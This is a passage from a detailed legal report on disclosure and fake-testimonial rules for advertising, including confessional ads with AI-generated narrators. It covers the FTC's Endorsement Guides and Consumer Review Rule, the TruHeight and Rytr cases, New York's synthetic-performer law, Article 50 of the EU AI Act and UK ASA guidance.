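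Other common disclosures fail for similar reasons. People who see a post can easily miss a disclosure that appears only on the influencer's profile page. A platform's built-in label is not enough by itself if it appears in small white letters over a light picture, beside other text, in a post that lasts five seconds. A notice that people can read on a computer but not on a phone is inadequate because some of the audience will use phones.

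FTC staff suggest labeling ads with plain terms such as "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement". They advise against "Promoted" and warn that people may take "Sponsored by [company]" to mean that the company funded the content without influencing it. They also say that when people choose what to view by looking at pictures, the notice may have to be on the picture itself, which in the WellWithHer carousel would be the selfie.

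FTC staff judge a disclosure by whether people recognise the advertisement as an advertisement. That is a demanding standard, since most readers in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment did not recognise the paid article as advertising even with the plainest label. The FTC would look at the particular advertisement and its audience, not at that experiment, but a seller cannot assume that adding a label is enough.

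### One story, six speakers

Suppose six people post the story of the hidden injections, the sister's message and the reminder from the app. The first five versions are hypothetical, and the sixth is the kind of post that Harrison Dupré found.

| Who posts the story | Is a disclosure due? | Could it cure the deception? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller, under its own name | Not of the source; yes if the woman is not a real customer | Yes, if it is clear that she is not a customer |
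| A creator paid by the seller | Yes | Yes, if the story is true |
| An affiliate on commission | Yes | Yes, if the story is true |
| An employee | Yes | Yes, if the story is true |
| An unpaid customer | No | There is nothing to cure |
| An invented narrator | Yes | An ad disclosure alone could not |

In an example from FTC staff, a paint company's deck video appears in a social media feed under the company's name. Users know they did not choose to follow the company, so they recognise the post as advertising and need no notice before they play the video. The video itself needs a notice because it looks like an independent home-improvement programme.

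The same reasoning applies to a post from an account called "Enzo". The name reveals the source, but viewers would probably still take the weeping woman for a customer. When advertisements seem to show actual consumers, the FTC expects the seller to use actual consumers or disclose clearly that the people shown are not. If the seller reposts a story it paid a woman to tell on her own account, it should disclose the payment again, because its followers would not expect her to have been paid. "WellWithHer" is different because its name does not identify a company.

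A woman who takes a GLP-1 drug and uses the app is paid to describe how her sister found out. She has to disclose the payment, and she should do so before people start viewing. The staff guide gives the example of a popular maker of humorous videos whom a snack company pays to make one about its crackers. Viewers will realise that the video is an advertisement, but they would not have expected that when they chose to play it. A clear notice on the first picture would solve the problem. The woman may work from a script as long as it matches her experience.

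The notice would not help if she had made up the sister or never used the app. In June 2026, Techdirt covered a Wall Street Journal report that influencers hired by Polymarket, a betting platform, had faked winning bets. If one of those videos had carried a label such as "paid partnership," viewers would have known about the money but still believed in the win.

Both the creator and the seller can be liable for a story that the creator knows is false. The FTC also holds advertising agencies responsible if they help to create or spread endorsements that they know, or should know, are deceptive. The Danish companies that blamed outside agencies for their invented customers would have had little defence in the United States. The FTC expects sellers to instruct the people who endorse their products, monitor them and act when they break the rules. Sellers who do this are less likely to face a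 case, but they can still be held liable.

The narrator may be an affiliate who uses the app and writes the story herself, without being hired to, then adds a link that earns her a commission on each subscription. The FTC gives the example of a coffee lover who reviews coffee makers independently but receives a share of sales made through links on the blog. The blogger has to disclose the commission because readers might trust the reviews less if they knew about it. The narrator has to do the same, and her disclosure should be beside the story. If it appears only next to the link on her profile page, many people will read the story without seeing it. If the story is true and readers know about the commission, they are left with no false impression.

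An employee of the seller may post the story from a personal account. Even if the story is entirely true, as it may be since people who work for drug companies may well take the drugs, the employee's connection to the seller still matters. In an FTC example, a manufacturer's employee recommends its new product on an online forum about robots without mentioning the job. The employee should disclose the job, and the employer should train its staff. If the employer directed the posts or had reason to know about them, it should also monitor the posts.

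In 2010, the FTC settled with a public relations firm whose employees had reviewed a client's games in Apple's app store while posing as ordinary players. If a contractor or employee wrote the UI Bakery posts on Reddit, that person would have had to disclose their connection to the company, but the company's own responsibility would depend partly on what it knew.

**The unpaid customer.** This narrator paid for the app herself and wants to tell people about her sister. Her post is not an endorsement because she has no connection to the seller, like the dog owner in the FTC's example who buys a new brand of food. She doesn't have to disclose anything, even if the story sounds like an advertisement or she asked a chatbot to tidy it up. A free trial would not necessarily change that. In a variation on the FTC's example, a shop gives the dog owner a coupon for a free bag without anyone asking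 for a review, and the FTC still does not attribute the post to the manufacturer.

A customer's story becomes an endorsement if the seller puts it on its home page, even if the seller never paid her. The seller then has to be able to support what she implies about the product and, if her results are unusual, tell people what results are typical. An enthusiastic post without a disclosure is not necessarily a violation.

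**The invented narrator.** The narrator, the sister and the hidden injections are all made up. If viewers believe the narrator is real, the post is an endorsement under the 2023 definition, and it fails the requirement of genuine use because nobody used the product. The US advertising industry's own regulator, the National Advertising Division (NAD), takes the same view. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes an NAD vice president as saying that a virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product".

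Adding "Ad" to the selfie would tell viewers that a company was behind the post, but many would still think the woman was a real customer. An AI label would not be enough either, because viewers might assume that a real woman had used a generated picture to protect her privacy. The notice the FTC requires when the people in an advertisement are not actual consumers could work, but it would have to be on the pictures and state plainly that the woman and her family are fictional. That notice would take away most of the advertisement's force as a confession, and the seller would still need evidence for any claim about the product.

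### Obvious fiction

Advertisements don't always have to disclose that a customer is invented. For example, the FTC calls the scene with the two shoppers in the detergent commercial an "obviously fictional dramatization". In another FTC example, a spokesperson with what seems to be a hidden camera asks people in a crowded cafeteria for their honest opinions of a breakfast cereal. Like the shoppers, these people are unnamed, but viewers may well think they are real customers. If they are actors, the advertisement should clearly disclose it.

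The WellWithHer woman falls in the same category as the people in the cafeteria. The FTC needs to show only that a significant minority of viewers believed in her. A seller could argue that the post was obvious fiction because Harrison Dupré found the woman obviously AI-generated, but a journalist who investigates such images is better at spotting them than most viewers. Viewers can also recognise that a picture is artificial without realising that the story is.

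*The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026), a CNN report, describes an advertisement by the supplement company Resilia. In it, a cartoon landscaper sings about sleeping with the wife of a Jewish billionaire heir and getting the family's secret of long life, aged garlic, out of her. He gives the garlic to his elderly father and loses his job over the affair. Viewers learn that the product is garlic capsules only after more than six minutes of the seven-minute video.

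In another of the company's videos, a Black woman in her fifties sings that her husband cheated on her after she gained weight, and that she then transformed her body. AI made the animation and music cheap enough for Resilia to run more than 8,000 advertisements on Google's services in a year and a half, about 7,000 of them on YouTube. It ran about 480 more on Meta's platforms.

These songs follow the pattern of a confessional advertisement, with a secret, shame and a product that appears late. But few people would think the landscaper is a real customer, so his song is probably not an endorsement, and the rule about genuine use would not apply. The woman's song is less certain because some viewers may think the cartoon retells a real customer's weight loss. If a significant minority did, the seller would need either a real customer or a notice that there was none. A line such as "based on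 a true story" would make viewers much more likely to think the customer was real.

An ad's format can also mislead people about who is speaking to them. Resilia buys advertising space, often between YouTube's short videos, and people who recognise the slot are not misled in this way. If the company posted the same cartoon through an unmarked account as ordinary entertainment, people could watch for six minutes before discovering that it was an ad. A notice at that point would be too late, just as it was too late for the encyclopedia salespeople to correct the deception once they were inside the house.

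Advertisers are also responsible for the product claims they make in fiction. In one of the FTC staff's examples, players of a video game pass billboards for real products. Players recognise the billboards as advertisements, so no disclosure is necessary, but the advertisers are still liable for any deceptive claim on them. If the singing characters in Resilia's cartoons lead viewers to believe that garlic capsules lengthen life or that oregano oil causes weight loss, the company needs evidence for those claims.

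## Invented narrators: the FTC's review rule and its first cases

The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, the general ban on deceptive practices, but it can ask a court for civil penalties when a company knowingly breaks one of the agency's formal rules. One such rule, the Consumer Review Rule (16 CFR Part 465), took effect on 21 October 2024 and prohibits businesses from passing off invented customers as real ones.

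In the notice introducing the rule, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the FTC acknowledged that Section 5 already prohibited all the practices the rule banned, but said it wanted a stronger deterrent and a faster way to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court had held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not use its usual type of lawsuit to win refunds for consumers. To get refunds after that decision, the FTC had to win an administrative case, wait for any appeal, and then prove fraud or dishonesty in a separate lawsuit. When a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency can seek refunds and penalties in a single lawsuit.

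### The three forbidden misrepresentations

Section 465.2, the part of the rule most relevant to confessional advertisements, bars a business from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether they used or otherwise experienced the product, or what that experience was. The misrepresentation can be implied, so leaving out the words "I am a customer" does not exempt a seller.

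WellWithHer's weeping woman does not exist, so the ad breaks the rule if viewers take her for a real person. The Chicago politicians who praised Paine's Celery Compound existed but had never tasted it. A customer who lost 10 pounds but says she lost 30 misrepresents her experience. The ban covers claims about what happened to the person, not opinions, so a customer who calls an app "the best thing I ever downloaded" does not break the rule through enthusiasm alone.

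The rule includes the word "materially" because of a dispute over the draft, which would have banned any review or testimonial by someone who does not exist. Two trade associations objected that this would cover satire, and the FTC realised it could also cover virtual influencers. Under the final version, a business breaks the rule only if it misleads people about something that matters. An advertisement can therefore feature the virtual influencer Lil Miquela, as long as it doesn't lead people to think she is a human customer.

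An actor may also play a real customer. If the actor is much fitter than the customer, the advertisement may still be deceptive under the Endorsement Guides, but the FTC did not intend section 465.2 to cover that kind of misrepresentation.

The FTC intended the rule to cover AI-generated reviews and hoped it would discourage people from using AI to produce fake ones in bulk. But the three tests don't mention software. An employee who invents a testimonial from a grateful mother breaks the rule whether they write it themselves or ask a chatbot to. A real patient who has a chatbot write a testimonial from her notes does not break it, unless the chatbot adds something that didn't happen to her and the advertisement keeps it. An investigator therefore doesn't need to prove that AI wrote a story, and that proof alone would not establish a violation.

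### Why a story on TikTok is a testimonial

The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation by a real or supposed consumer that appears on a site, or a section of one, meant for collecting and showing people's reviews. Reviews on Yelp and on a shop's product pages meet this definition. When a consumer group asked whether Reddit posts counted, the FTC said they did not, because people do not submit them as reviews in a place set aside for reviews. The same reasoning applies to TikTok and Instagram feeds.

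The rule defines a testimonial much as the Endorsement Guides define an endorsement, except that the speaker must seem to have used or otherwise experienced the product. A testimonial can appear anywhere and can consist of only a person's name or likeness, so a confessional advertisement can be a testimonial even if the narrator never praises the product. In one FTC example, a company pays a blogger to write a "review", which counts as a testimonial under the rule. A genuine customer review also becomes a testimonial when a company copies it into an advertisement.

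A Reddit post by an unpaid customer is neither a review nor a testimonial, because nobody is using it to advertise. The UI Bakery posts would be testimonials if the company or its contractor wrote them and readers took them for users' experiences. To tell whether the rule applies, an investigator needs evidence, beyond the posts themselves, of who was behind them.

The distinction between reviews and testimonials matters little for invented narrators, since section 465.2 covers both. It matters more when a seller pays for praise, because section 465.4 applies only to reviews. That section bans offering money or other rewards for reviews that express a particular sentiment, such as a discount for a five-star rating. A company can therefore pay a TikTok creator to praise its product without breaking section 465.4, though the story must still be true and Section 5 requires the creator to disclose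 the payment.

Section 465.2 poses little legal risk to platforms. The FTC exempted businesses that merely host consumer reviews, and it does not consider a site that hosts a discussion to be making the advertisements that appear in it. TikTok would not violate this section just because a seller posted a testimonial from an invented patient there.

### What the seller has to know

A business that creates the false story breaks the rule even if it didn't know the story was false. When a business pays someone for a review, or spreads a testimonial about its own products, it breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known that the review or testimonial was false. The same standard applies when it gets false reviews from its staff, its agents or their close relatives for another company's website.

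This standard would determine the liability of a seller like the Danish companies that said outside agencies had made their advertisements. If such an agency invented a customer for the American market, the agency would break the rule by creating the testimonial, since agencies count as businesses. The seller would also break it if it should have realised that the customer was invented.

Several businesses wanted the FTC to require actual knowledge, while Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wanted no knowledge requirement. The FTC kept the "should have known" standard but did not create a general duty to investigate. A company does not break the rule merely by lacking a programme for monitoring its endorsers. But it may be liable if it ignores warning signs, such as a flood of reviews within a short time, reviews of the wrong product, or a named reviewer who was never a customer.

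The FTC's most useful example for scripted stories involves Google and the radio company iHeartMedia. The FTC alleged that Google asked radio presenters to record testimonials for a smartphone from a standard script, then refused to give them the phone when iHeartMedia asked for it. The FTC advises that a business supplying the words of a testimonial should have a reasonable basis for thinking they are true of the person who says them. A seller who sends a dozen creators the same AI-written story about a sister and a hidden injection pen would have trouble meeting that standard.

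Whoever commissioned the Tea videos would also have had a warning sign, if they looked, in the Miami creator's endless supply of betrayals.

To win civil penalties, the FTC must also prove that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and broke the rule, or that a court can fairly infer this from the facts of the case. This higher standard comes from the FTC Act, so the agency could not lower it in the rule. It applies only to penalties, so a business that breaks the rule may have to compensate consumers regardless of what it knew about the law.

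### True stories with a hidden payment

Suppose a woman takes a GLP-1 drug, uses a tracking app and has hidden her injections from her sister. The app's maker pays her $500 to say so on TikTok, and she does not mention the money. The post passes all three tests in section 465.2 because she exists, she used the product, and her account is accurate. Hiding the payment still makes the post deceptive under Section 5.

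The rule's disclosure requirements cover only company insiders. Under section 465.5, officers and managers must disclose their position when they review or endorse their own company's products. A company must also make sure that a testimonial it spreads discloses the speaker's job, if it knew or should have known that the speaker was an employee or agent. When a trade association asked how an influencer should disclose a paid arrangement with a brand, the FTC replied that the rule does not cover such disclosures. Hiding the arrangement could still violate the FTC Act, according to a question-and-answer guide published by the National Law Review.

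The table assumes that each story is on social media and that viewers think it is an ordinary personal post.

| Who tells the story | Section 5 | Consumer Review Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A narrator invented by the seller | Deceptive | Breach |
| A paid creator who makes up the experience | Deceptive | Breach by the seller if it knew or should have known; the creator may also be liable |
| A paid creator who tells the truth but hides the payment | Deceptive | No breach |
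| A manager who tells the truth but hides the job | Deceptive | Breach |
| An ordinary employee who posts unprompted and hides the job | Probably deceptive | No breach |
| An unpaid customer who tells the truth | Lawful | No breach |

This gap is large because hidden payment seems to be so common. Many of the undisclosed Twitter posts in Ershov and colleagues' estimate may have been accurate. The people who wrote or sponsored those accurate posts risk an FTC order and perhaps a lawsuit, but not a penalty for each post under this rule.

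The FTC limited the rule to conduct that it considered clearly deceptive and had shown to be common. There is usually a definite answer to whether a person exists, but the FTC says that whether a label such as "#ad" is adequate depends on the context. Businesses could reasonably object to a fine of more than $50,000 for a borderline label. But a narrower rule could have covered complete failures to disclose a payment, which are not borderline.

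Because of this gap, investigators have reason to check whether a story is true even when they already know it was paid for. Evidence that Tea paid the Miami creator would support a Section 5 case, but evidence that her husband had never had a mistress, or that she had never used the app, would bring the same videos under the rule and expose whoever was responsible to penalties.

### TruHeight's invented parents

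The FTC's most detailed case so far under the rule involves TruHeight, a brand of gummies, capsules and protein shakes that supposedly make children and teenagers taller. Its owner, Vanilla Chip LLC of Las Vegas, has sold the products since at least 2020 and charged $120 for a bundle called the "Max Height Kit". The FTC announced the case in April 2026 and issued the final *Complaint* on 14 July. The company and its two chief executives, Eden Stelmach and Justin Rapoport, settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them.

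Until at least November 2024, TruHeight's website displayed several thousand five-star reviews. The FTC alleges that employees wrote many of them without drawing on their own use of the products. In one, a parent at first doubts a 13-year-old daughter who says she is taller, then reports, "we checked, and yep, she's an inch taller!" In another, a doctor says a girl's bone growth is stagnating. She takes the gummies, grows about three inches in four months, and the doctor finds her bones healthier.

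These stories are much shorter than WellWithHer's, but they use some of the same devices. The parents begin with doubt or worry, a child or a doctor provides the evidence, and the product solves the problem. The invented stories also made up for gaps in the company's scientific evidence. TruHeight relied mainly on a six-month study of 32 participants, which it had sponsored itself. According to the FTC, the study was too small and too short, was not properly randomised, did not control for sleep or nutrition, and tested only one of the products.

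The company also bought praise from real customers. In 2021 and 2022 it offered a free product to people who left a five-star review on Amazon and sent a screenshot. In April 2023 Rapoport personally asked two people for Amazon reviews and offered to refund their purchases once they told him they had left five stars. From at least December 2023 until November 2024, customers could get 10% off their next order for posting a five-star review with a picture on TruHeight's own website.

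#### The bots

In May 2023, TruHeight hired a contractor to run automated accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The accounts posed as ordinary users, commented on the company's posts and replied to people who had responded to them. Stelmach told the contractor to "make sure to use VPN's and different IP addresses" so that Facebook would not detect the accounts. A VPN, or virtual private network, hides where an internet connection comes from.

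By October, Stelmach was complaining that Facebook and Instagram had suspended almost 50 of the bots in a week and that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people". The contractor replied that TruHeight had bought 156 accounts from a vendor and that about 20 more were made in-house. Only 85 of the bought accounts and 12 of the in-house ones were still working, so the company had lost about 79 of roughly 176 accounts, or 45%, in five months or less. The contractor said that this was "well in-line" with expectations, because the platforms had good detection tools and users also reported bots.

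The contractor also explained that ChatGPT was writing the comments, and defended their quality by saying that only 15 in every 100 were flagged. This number is weak evidence of the detection rate, because the contractor was defending the work to an unhappy client and did not say who had flagged the comments or how. If the number is right, it could explain why so many accounts failed. If each comment has a 15% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, an account that posts ten comments has about an 80% chance of being flagged at least once.

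In November 2023 the contractor sent Stelmach and Rapoport a list of the fake accounts, with activity figures and sample comments, some of which purported to describe consumers' experience with the products. The emails make this a rare case in which outsiders can see the order for the comments, the software that produced them and the client's complaint about the writing. Investigators with only the comments could have suspected bots but probably could not have proved who was paying for them.

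#### Which law applied

The bot comments in the complaint date from 2023, before the FTC had finished writing the rule, so the agency charged them under Section 5. The same count covers the employee-written reviews and the rewards for five-star ratings, regardless of date. Two counts under the rule, one for the fake reviewers on the website and one for the 10% discount, cover only conduct after 21 October 2024. In the remaining two counts, the FTC alleges that the company lacked evidence for its claims about height and falsely said that clinical tests had proved them.

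The first full case about invented customers under the rule therefore concerns employees' reviews on a company website, not AI-generated comments. If TruHeight did the same thing with bots today, comments describing customers' experiences would probably count as testimonials by people who do not exist. Section 465.8 might also apply. It bans buying fake signs of social media influence, including comments by bots, if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake and they misrepresent the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose.

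### What a hundred fake stories could cost

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, up from $51,744 when the FTC published the rule in August 2024. The FTC normally raises the maximum every January for inflation, as the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) explains, and the current amount took effect on 17 January 2025.

Penalty amounts did not increase in 2026 because the calculation requires a consumer price figure for October 2025, which the statistics agency did not have after government funding lapsed that autumn. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to cancel the adjustment, and on 17 April it instructed them to keep using the 2025 amounts, according to the Federal Register (2026).

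If a company published 100 invented stories and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be 100 × $53,088, or $5,308,800. The court could set a much lower penalty. The FTC Act requires it to consider the company's culpability, its past conduct, its ability to pay and how the penalty would affect its ability to stay in business. Courts will also decide how to count violations, and it isn't obvious whether an identical story posted from ten accounts is one violation or ten.

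The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the TruHeight case set the amount owed at $4 million but requires the respondents to pay only $750,000 of it. They had set aside $300,000 in a lawyer's account and were to pay the rest in two instalments of $225,000, four and eight months after the order took effect. When it announced the final order, which the commissioners approved by two votes to none, the FTC said it had suspended the other $3.25 million because the respondents could not afford it. If the FTC finds that any of them hid assets or gave false financial information, that person or company will owe the full amount, less what has already been paid.

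The payment is about one-seventh of the theoretical maximum penalty for 100 stories. It equals the price of 6,250 Max Height Kits, and the company had made millions of dollars in sales.

The two amounts are different kinds of payment, however. The $4 million is monetary relief, not a civil penalty. The parties agreed to treat it as the consumer injury alleged in the complaint, and the FTC may use what it collects for refunds. The payment also settles the whole case, including the claims about children's height, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the invented parents.

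The order permanently bars the respondents from misrepresenting that a reviewer or testimonialist exists, used the product or had a particular experience. Doing so again may cost them more, because breaking a final FTC order carries a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the table in the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The order binds Stelmach and Rapoport personally, so they cannot avoid the ban by closing the company and selling similar supplements under another name.

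For a company that has never faced the FTC, the deterrent is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The company has to consider the chance of being caught as well as the amount, and TruHeight's settlement shows that a business with little money left may pay less than a fifth of the alleged harm. The threat is more serious for a large company with plenty of money.

### The other early actions

The FTC first acted publicly under the rule on 22 December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect. It sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves prompted the letters. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the FTC's concerns included payments to employees for getting five-star reviews from friends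 and family, and reviews by people who had never used the product. The letters are not findings that anyone broke the law.

In October 2026 a federal court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation and its chief executive at the FTC's request. The company sold help to victims of sextortion, in which blackmailers threaten to publish someone's intimate images. The FTC alleges that the company made false promises and used deceptive reviews, according to Newsroom America. Victims are often too ashamed to ask friends for advice, so they may rely heavily on strangers' accounts of being helped.

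The agency's other early actions include cases against Growth Cave, which sold online business courses, and Premium Home Service. None of the cases described here involved a carousel or video in which an invented narrator reveals a secret. The rule's wording covers such stories, but how a court would apply it to them is untested.

### Rytr and the makers of writing tools

TruHeight's comments came from ChatGPT, but the FTC did not charge OpenAI, or even the contractor who ran the bots. The agency had once brought a case against the seller of an AI tool. In September 2024, a month before the review rule took effect, it announced a case against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant offered to write testimonials and reviews, among other kinds of text.

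A Rytr subscriber could type in a few words and receive a detailed review. According to the FTC, the software added specific details unrelated to what the subscriber had entered, and some subscribers generated hundreds or tens of thousands of reviews. The agency argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive, and that the service was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews while doing little good. It did not accuse Rytr of posting any reviews itself.

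The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two. The order, which became final in December 2024, required no payment. It barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials, but allowed the company to sell its other writing tools.

The argument for the order depends on what the tool did by default. If someone types "weight-loss app, helped a lot" and receives a story about a sister, a beach holiday and 22 lost pounds, the result is almost certainly false for that person. An honest customer would have to delete nearly everything the software had added. A real customer also seems unlikely to need thousands of reviews. Stopping the supplier would be easier than finding each buyer, especially when the buyers are small businesses using untraceable accounts.

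The two dissenting commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, thought the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do. A generated review is a draft that the user can correct, use as a model or throw away. The FTC counted drafts, not false reviews that had misled shoppers. Ferguson objected that the agency was treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud, and warned that this could turn honest developers into lawbreakers.

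Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC reopened the Rytr case and set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation, and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to review earlier orders for such burdens. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the law does not allow the agency to condemn a technology simply because people could misuse it.

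The dissenters' case is strong when the tool has many uses. A general chatbot can write an invented patient's story as easily as Rytr could, but it can also help a real patient with her spelling, and its maker usually cannot tell whether the patient is real. The order would probably have done little to reduce the number of fake stories, since anyone who lost access to Rytr's template could have used a chatbot instead.

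The argument is weaker for a feature that offers only testimonials and makes up the facts. The dissenters were right that a real customer could use it, but the FTC could have asked how many did. It could also have ordered a smaller change, such as requiring the software to ask for the customer's experience and leave blanks for missing details. That would have kept the honest use and removed the main reason for suspicion.

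The Consumer Review Rule doesn't settle whether a company is liable when its tool drafts a false review for a subscriber. Section 465.2 covers businesses that "sell" false reviews, including brokers who are paid to provide them. But the rule defines a consumer review as one that has been submitted and published, and a draft on a subscriber's screen doesn't meet that definition. A trade association asked the FTC to state that it has no express legal power to punish those who only help others deceive, but the FTC declined to address the point.

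A service that also publishes the stories is in a much weaker position. ReplyGuy, for example, both wrote comments about its clients' products and posted them on Reddit. If a service like that now posted a comment from an invented satisfied customer, it would be creating a testimonial for a paying client and could not say that somebody else had decided to use the draft.

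## Rules that require an AI label

The FTC's review rule treats an invented customer the same way whether a person or a chatbot made her up. But several newer rules require a notice, called an AI label, when AI made what people see or read. The label doesn't show who paid for the story, so a seller may also have to disclose that it is an ad.

Two versions of one confession, both told by a woman who doesn't exist, help to compare the rules. In the first, a seller's chatbot writes the story of the hidden injections and the sister's message, and the seller posts it as plain text from an ordinary-looking account, with the app's name near the end. In the second, the same words appear over an AI-generated photograph of a crying woman.

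### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York's law on "synthetic performers" in advertising took effect on 9 June 2026. Advertisers who know that their advertisement contains one must disclose it conspicuously. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure that generative AI or another algorithm creates or modifies to give the impression of a human performance, visual or audiovisual, and that is not recognisable as any particular real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. According to Protzmann's *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026), the law covers every advertisement published in New York, wherever the advertiser made it.

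The law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty to disclose applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. Enforcers therefore don't have to show that it was likely to mislead people, as the FTC must under Section 5. Proving what the advertiser knew may be harder, because the law requires actual knowledge, while the FTC's review rule often reaches sellers who should have known. A company like the Danish firms whose agencies supplied their satisfied customers could say, perhaps truthfully, that it never asked where the faces came from.

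The agency might also be able to argue that the law doesn't cover it. The law applies to someone who deals in a property or service and creates an advertisement for "any such property or service". An agency could say that it deals in advertising, not weight-loss apps. A court would have to decide whether that reading is right.

The law does not cover the plain-text confession, because written words are not a visual performance. It probably does cover the version with the weeping woman, although it does not specify whether a still photograph counts as a performance. A seller could have an AI voice read the confession in a podcast advertisement without a label, since the law exempts audio. The law also exempts newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry advertisements, probably including TikTok.

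MEDVi's altered photographs could also fall outside the law if the real people in them are still recognisable, because those people would not count as synthetic performers. Other laws protect a person's likeness.

The law does not define what counts as one violation. If a seller posted 100 carousels with invented women and each counted separately, the penalties would total $496,000 ($1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other 99), less than a tenth of the maximum for 100 invented stories under the FTC's rule. If the whole campaign counted as one violation, the seller would owe $1,000. Consumers cannot sue under the law and must rely on the state attorney general, whose office has begun receiving complaints, according to Net Influencer's *New York AI disclosure law draws first complaints*.

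### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. Providers must make their systems mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. They must also design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, which could matter for bots that reply to comments, as TruHeight's did. Deployers must tell people when they publish a "deep fake" or certain kinds of AI-generated text.

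These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with one exception. Providers whose systems were already on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the amending law that introduced this delay to July 2026. The delay has ended, and it never covered the visible labels that a seller has to add.

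#### The invented face

Under the AI Act, a deep fake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say an invented person can meet the resemblance condition if that person could plausibly exist, because realistic inventions can deceive people as well as copies can. A seller could still argue that an invented woman doesn't resemble any existing person. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 50 better than it fits the word "existing", and the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say.

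On the Commission's reading, the weeping woman needs a label. Deployers may label evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works in a way that does not spoil them, but advertisers will seldom qualify for this lighter rule. For example, the Commission excludes a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product and simulated consumers using a product in the style of a shopping channel. By contrast, it does not regard talking mice in a cheese advertisement as a deep fake. Resilia's singing cartoon landscaper would probably need no label for the same reason.

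The European Commission also says deployers must consider whether the likely audience includes children, older people or others who may be easier to mislead. Content can be a deep fake even if it would fool only those people. Moore's Janie would have needed a label even though many commenters recognised her as AI-generated. The label must be noticeable when someone first encounters the content, including while scrolling, and people must be able to perceive it without special tools, so a hidden machine-readable mark is not enough.

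A company that uses AI itself is responsible as a deployer, even if it is outside the EU, as long as it directs its advertisements there. If a company only commissions an agency and has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI, the agency is responsible for the label instead. The Danish companies' excuse would therefore help them more under Article 50 than under American law, at least if they really had left the decision to their agencies.

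Deployers do not have to label deep fakes they generated before 2 August 2026. Read literally, this would let a seller keep using faces made in July. For text, the date of publication matters, so a story that a chatbot wrote in July and a seller published in September has to meet the rules.

#### The plain text

Under those rules, deployers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the Commission, this does not cover the text of a company's advertisements unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A chatbot's story about a cheating husband and a dating app would probably need no AI label, even if it were entirely false.

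The story of the hidden injections is harder to classify. If the narrator's daughter remarks that she is "way less tired lately", the advertisement arguably makes a health claim, and the Commission's exclusion no longer clearly covers it. The story still might not need a label, because the seller could argue that a family anecdote was not published to inform the public. The Commission requires a label on a lifestyle website's AI-altered article comparing how diets affect a disease, so the duty would more easily cover a confession that discussed the medicine at length.

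A publisher can leave such text unlabelled if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include fact-checking, so a quick spelling check does not count. A seller using an invented narrator could hardly meet these conditions. A competent fact-checker would discover that the narrator does not exist, and the European Commission expects the name and contact details of the responsible person or organisation to be easy to find, which would reveal the seller.

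#### Fines and other law

The fine for breaching Article 50 can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The people running disguised accounts are unlikely to have signed it.

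The Commission notes that a label does not make a misleading advertisement lawful. EU consumer law separately forbids traders to pose as consumers, with or without AI, so a plain-text confession can be illegal even if it does not need an AI label.

### Regulators that judge the whole message

The United Kingdom has no general rule like New York's. *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* (2025), by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's self-regulator, explains that the ASA's codes contain no rules specific to AI and that UK law imposes no general duty to disclose its use. The ASA suggests that advertisers ask whether an ad is likely to mislead people without a disclosure and, if so, whether the disclosure would clarify the message or contradict it.

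The second question is more useful for a confession. The ASA considers it likely to be misleading if a cosmetics company shows an AI-generated image of results that the product does not achieve, even if a notice says the image is AI-generated. But it thinks a notice that an influencer is AI-generated could help correct a false impression in some cases. Wiggin's *How to use AI in Ads* summarises later advice that applies the existing rules on misleading claims and testimonials to deepfakes. For the two confessions, the ASA's approach gives the same answer, since both present an invented customer as real.

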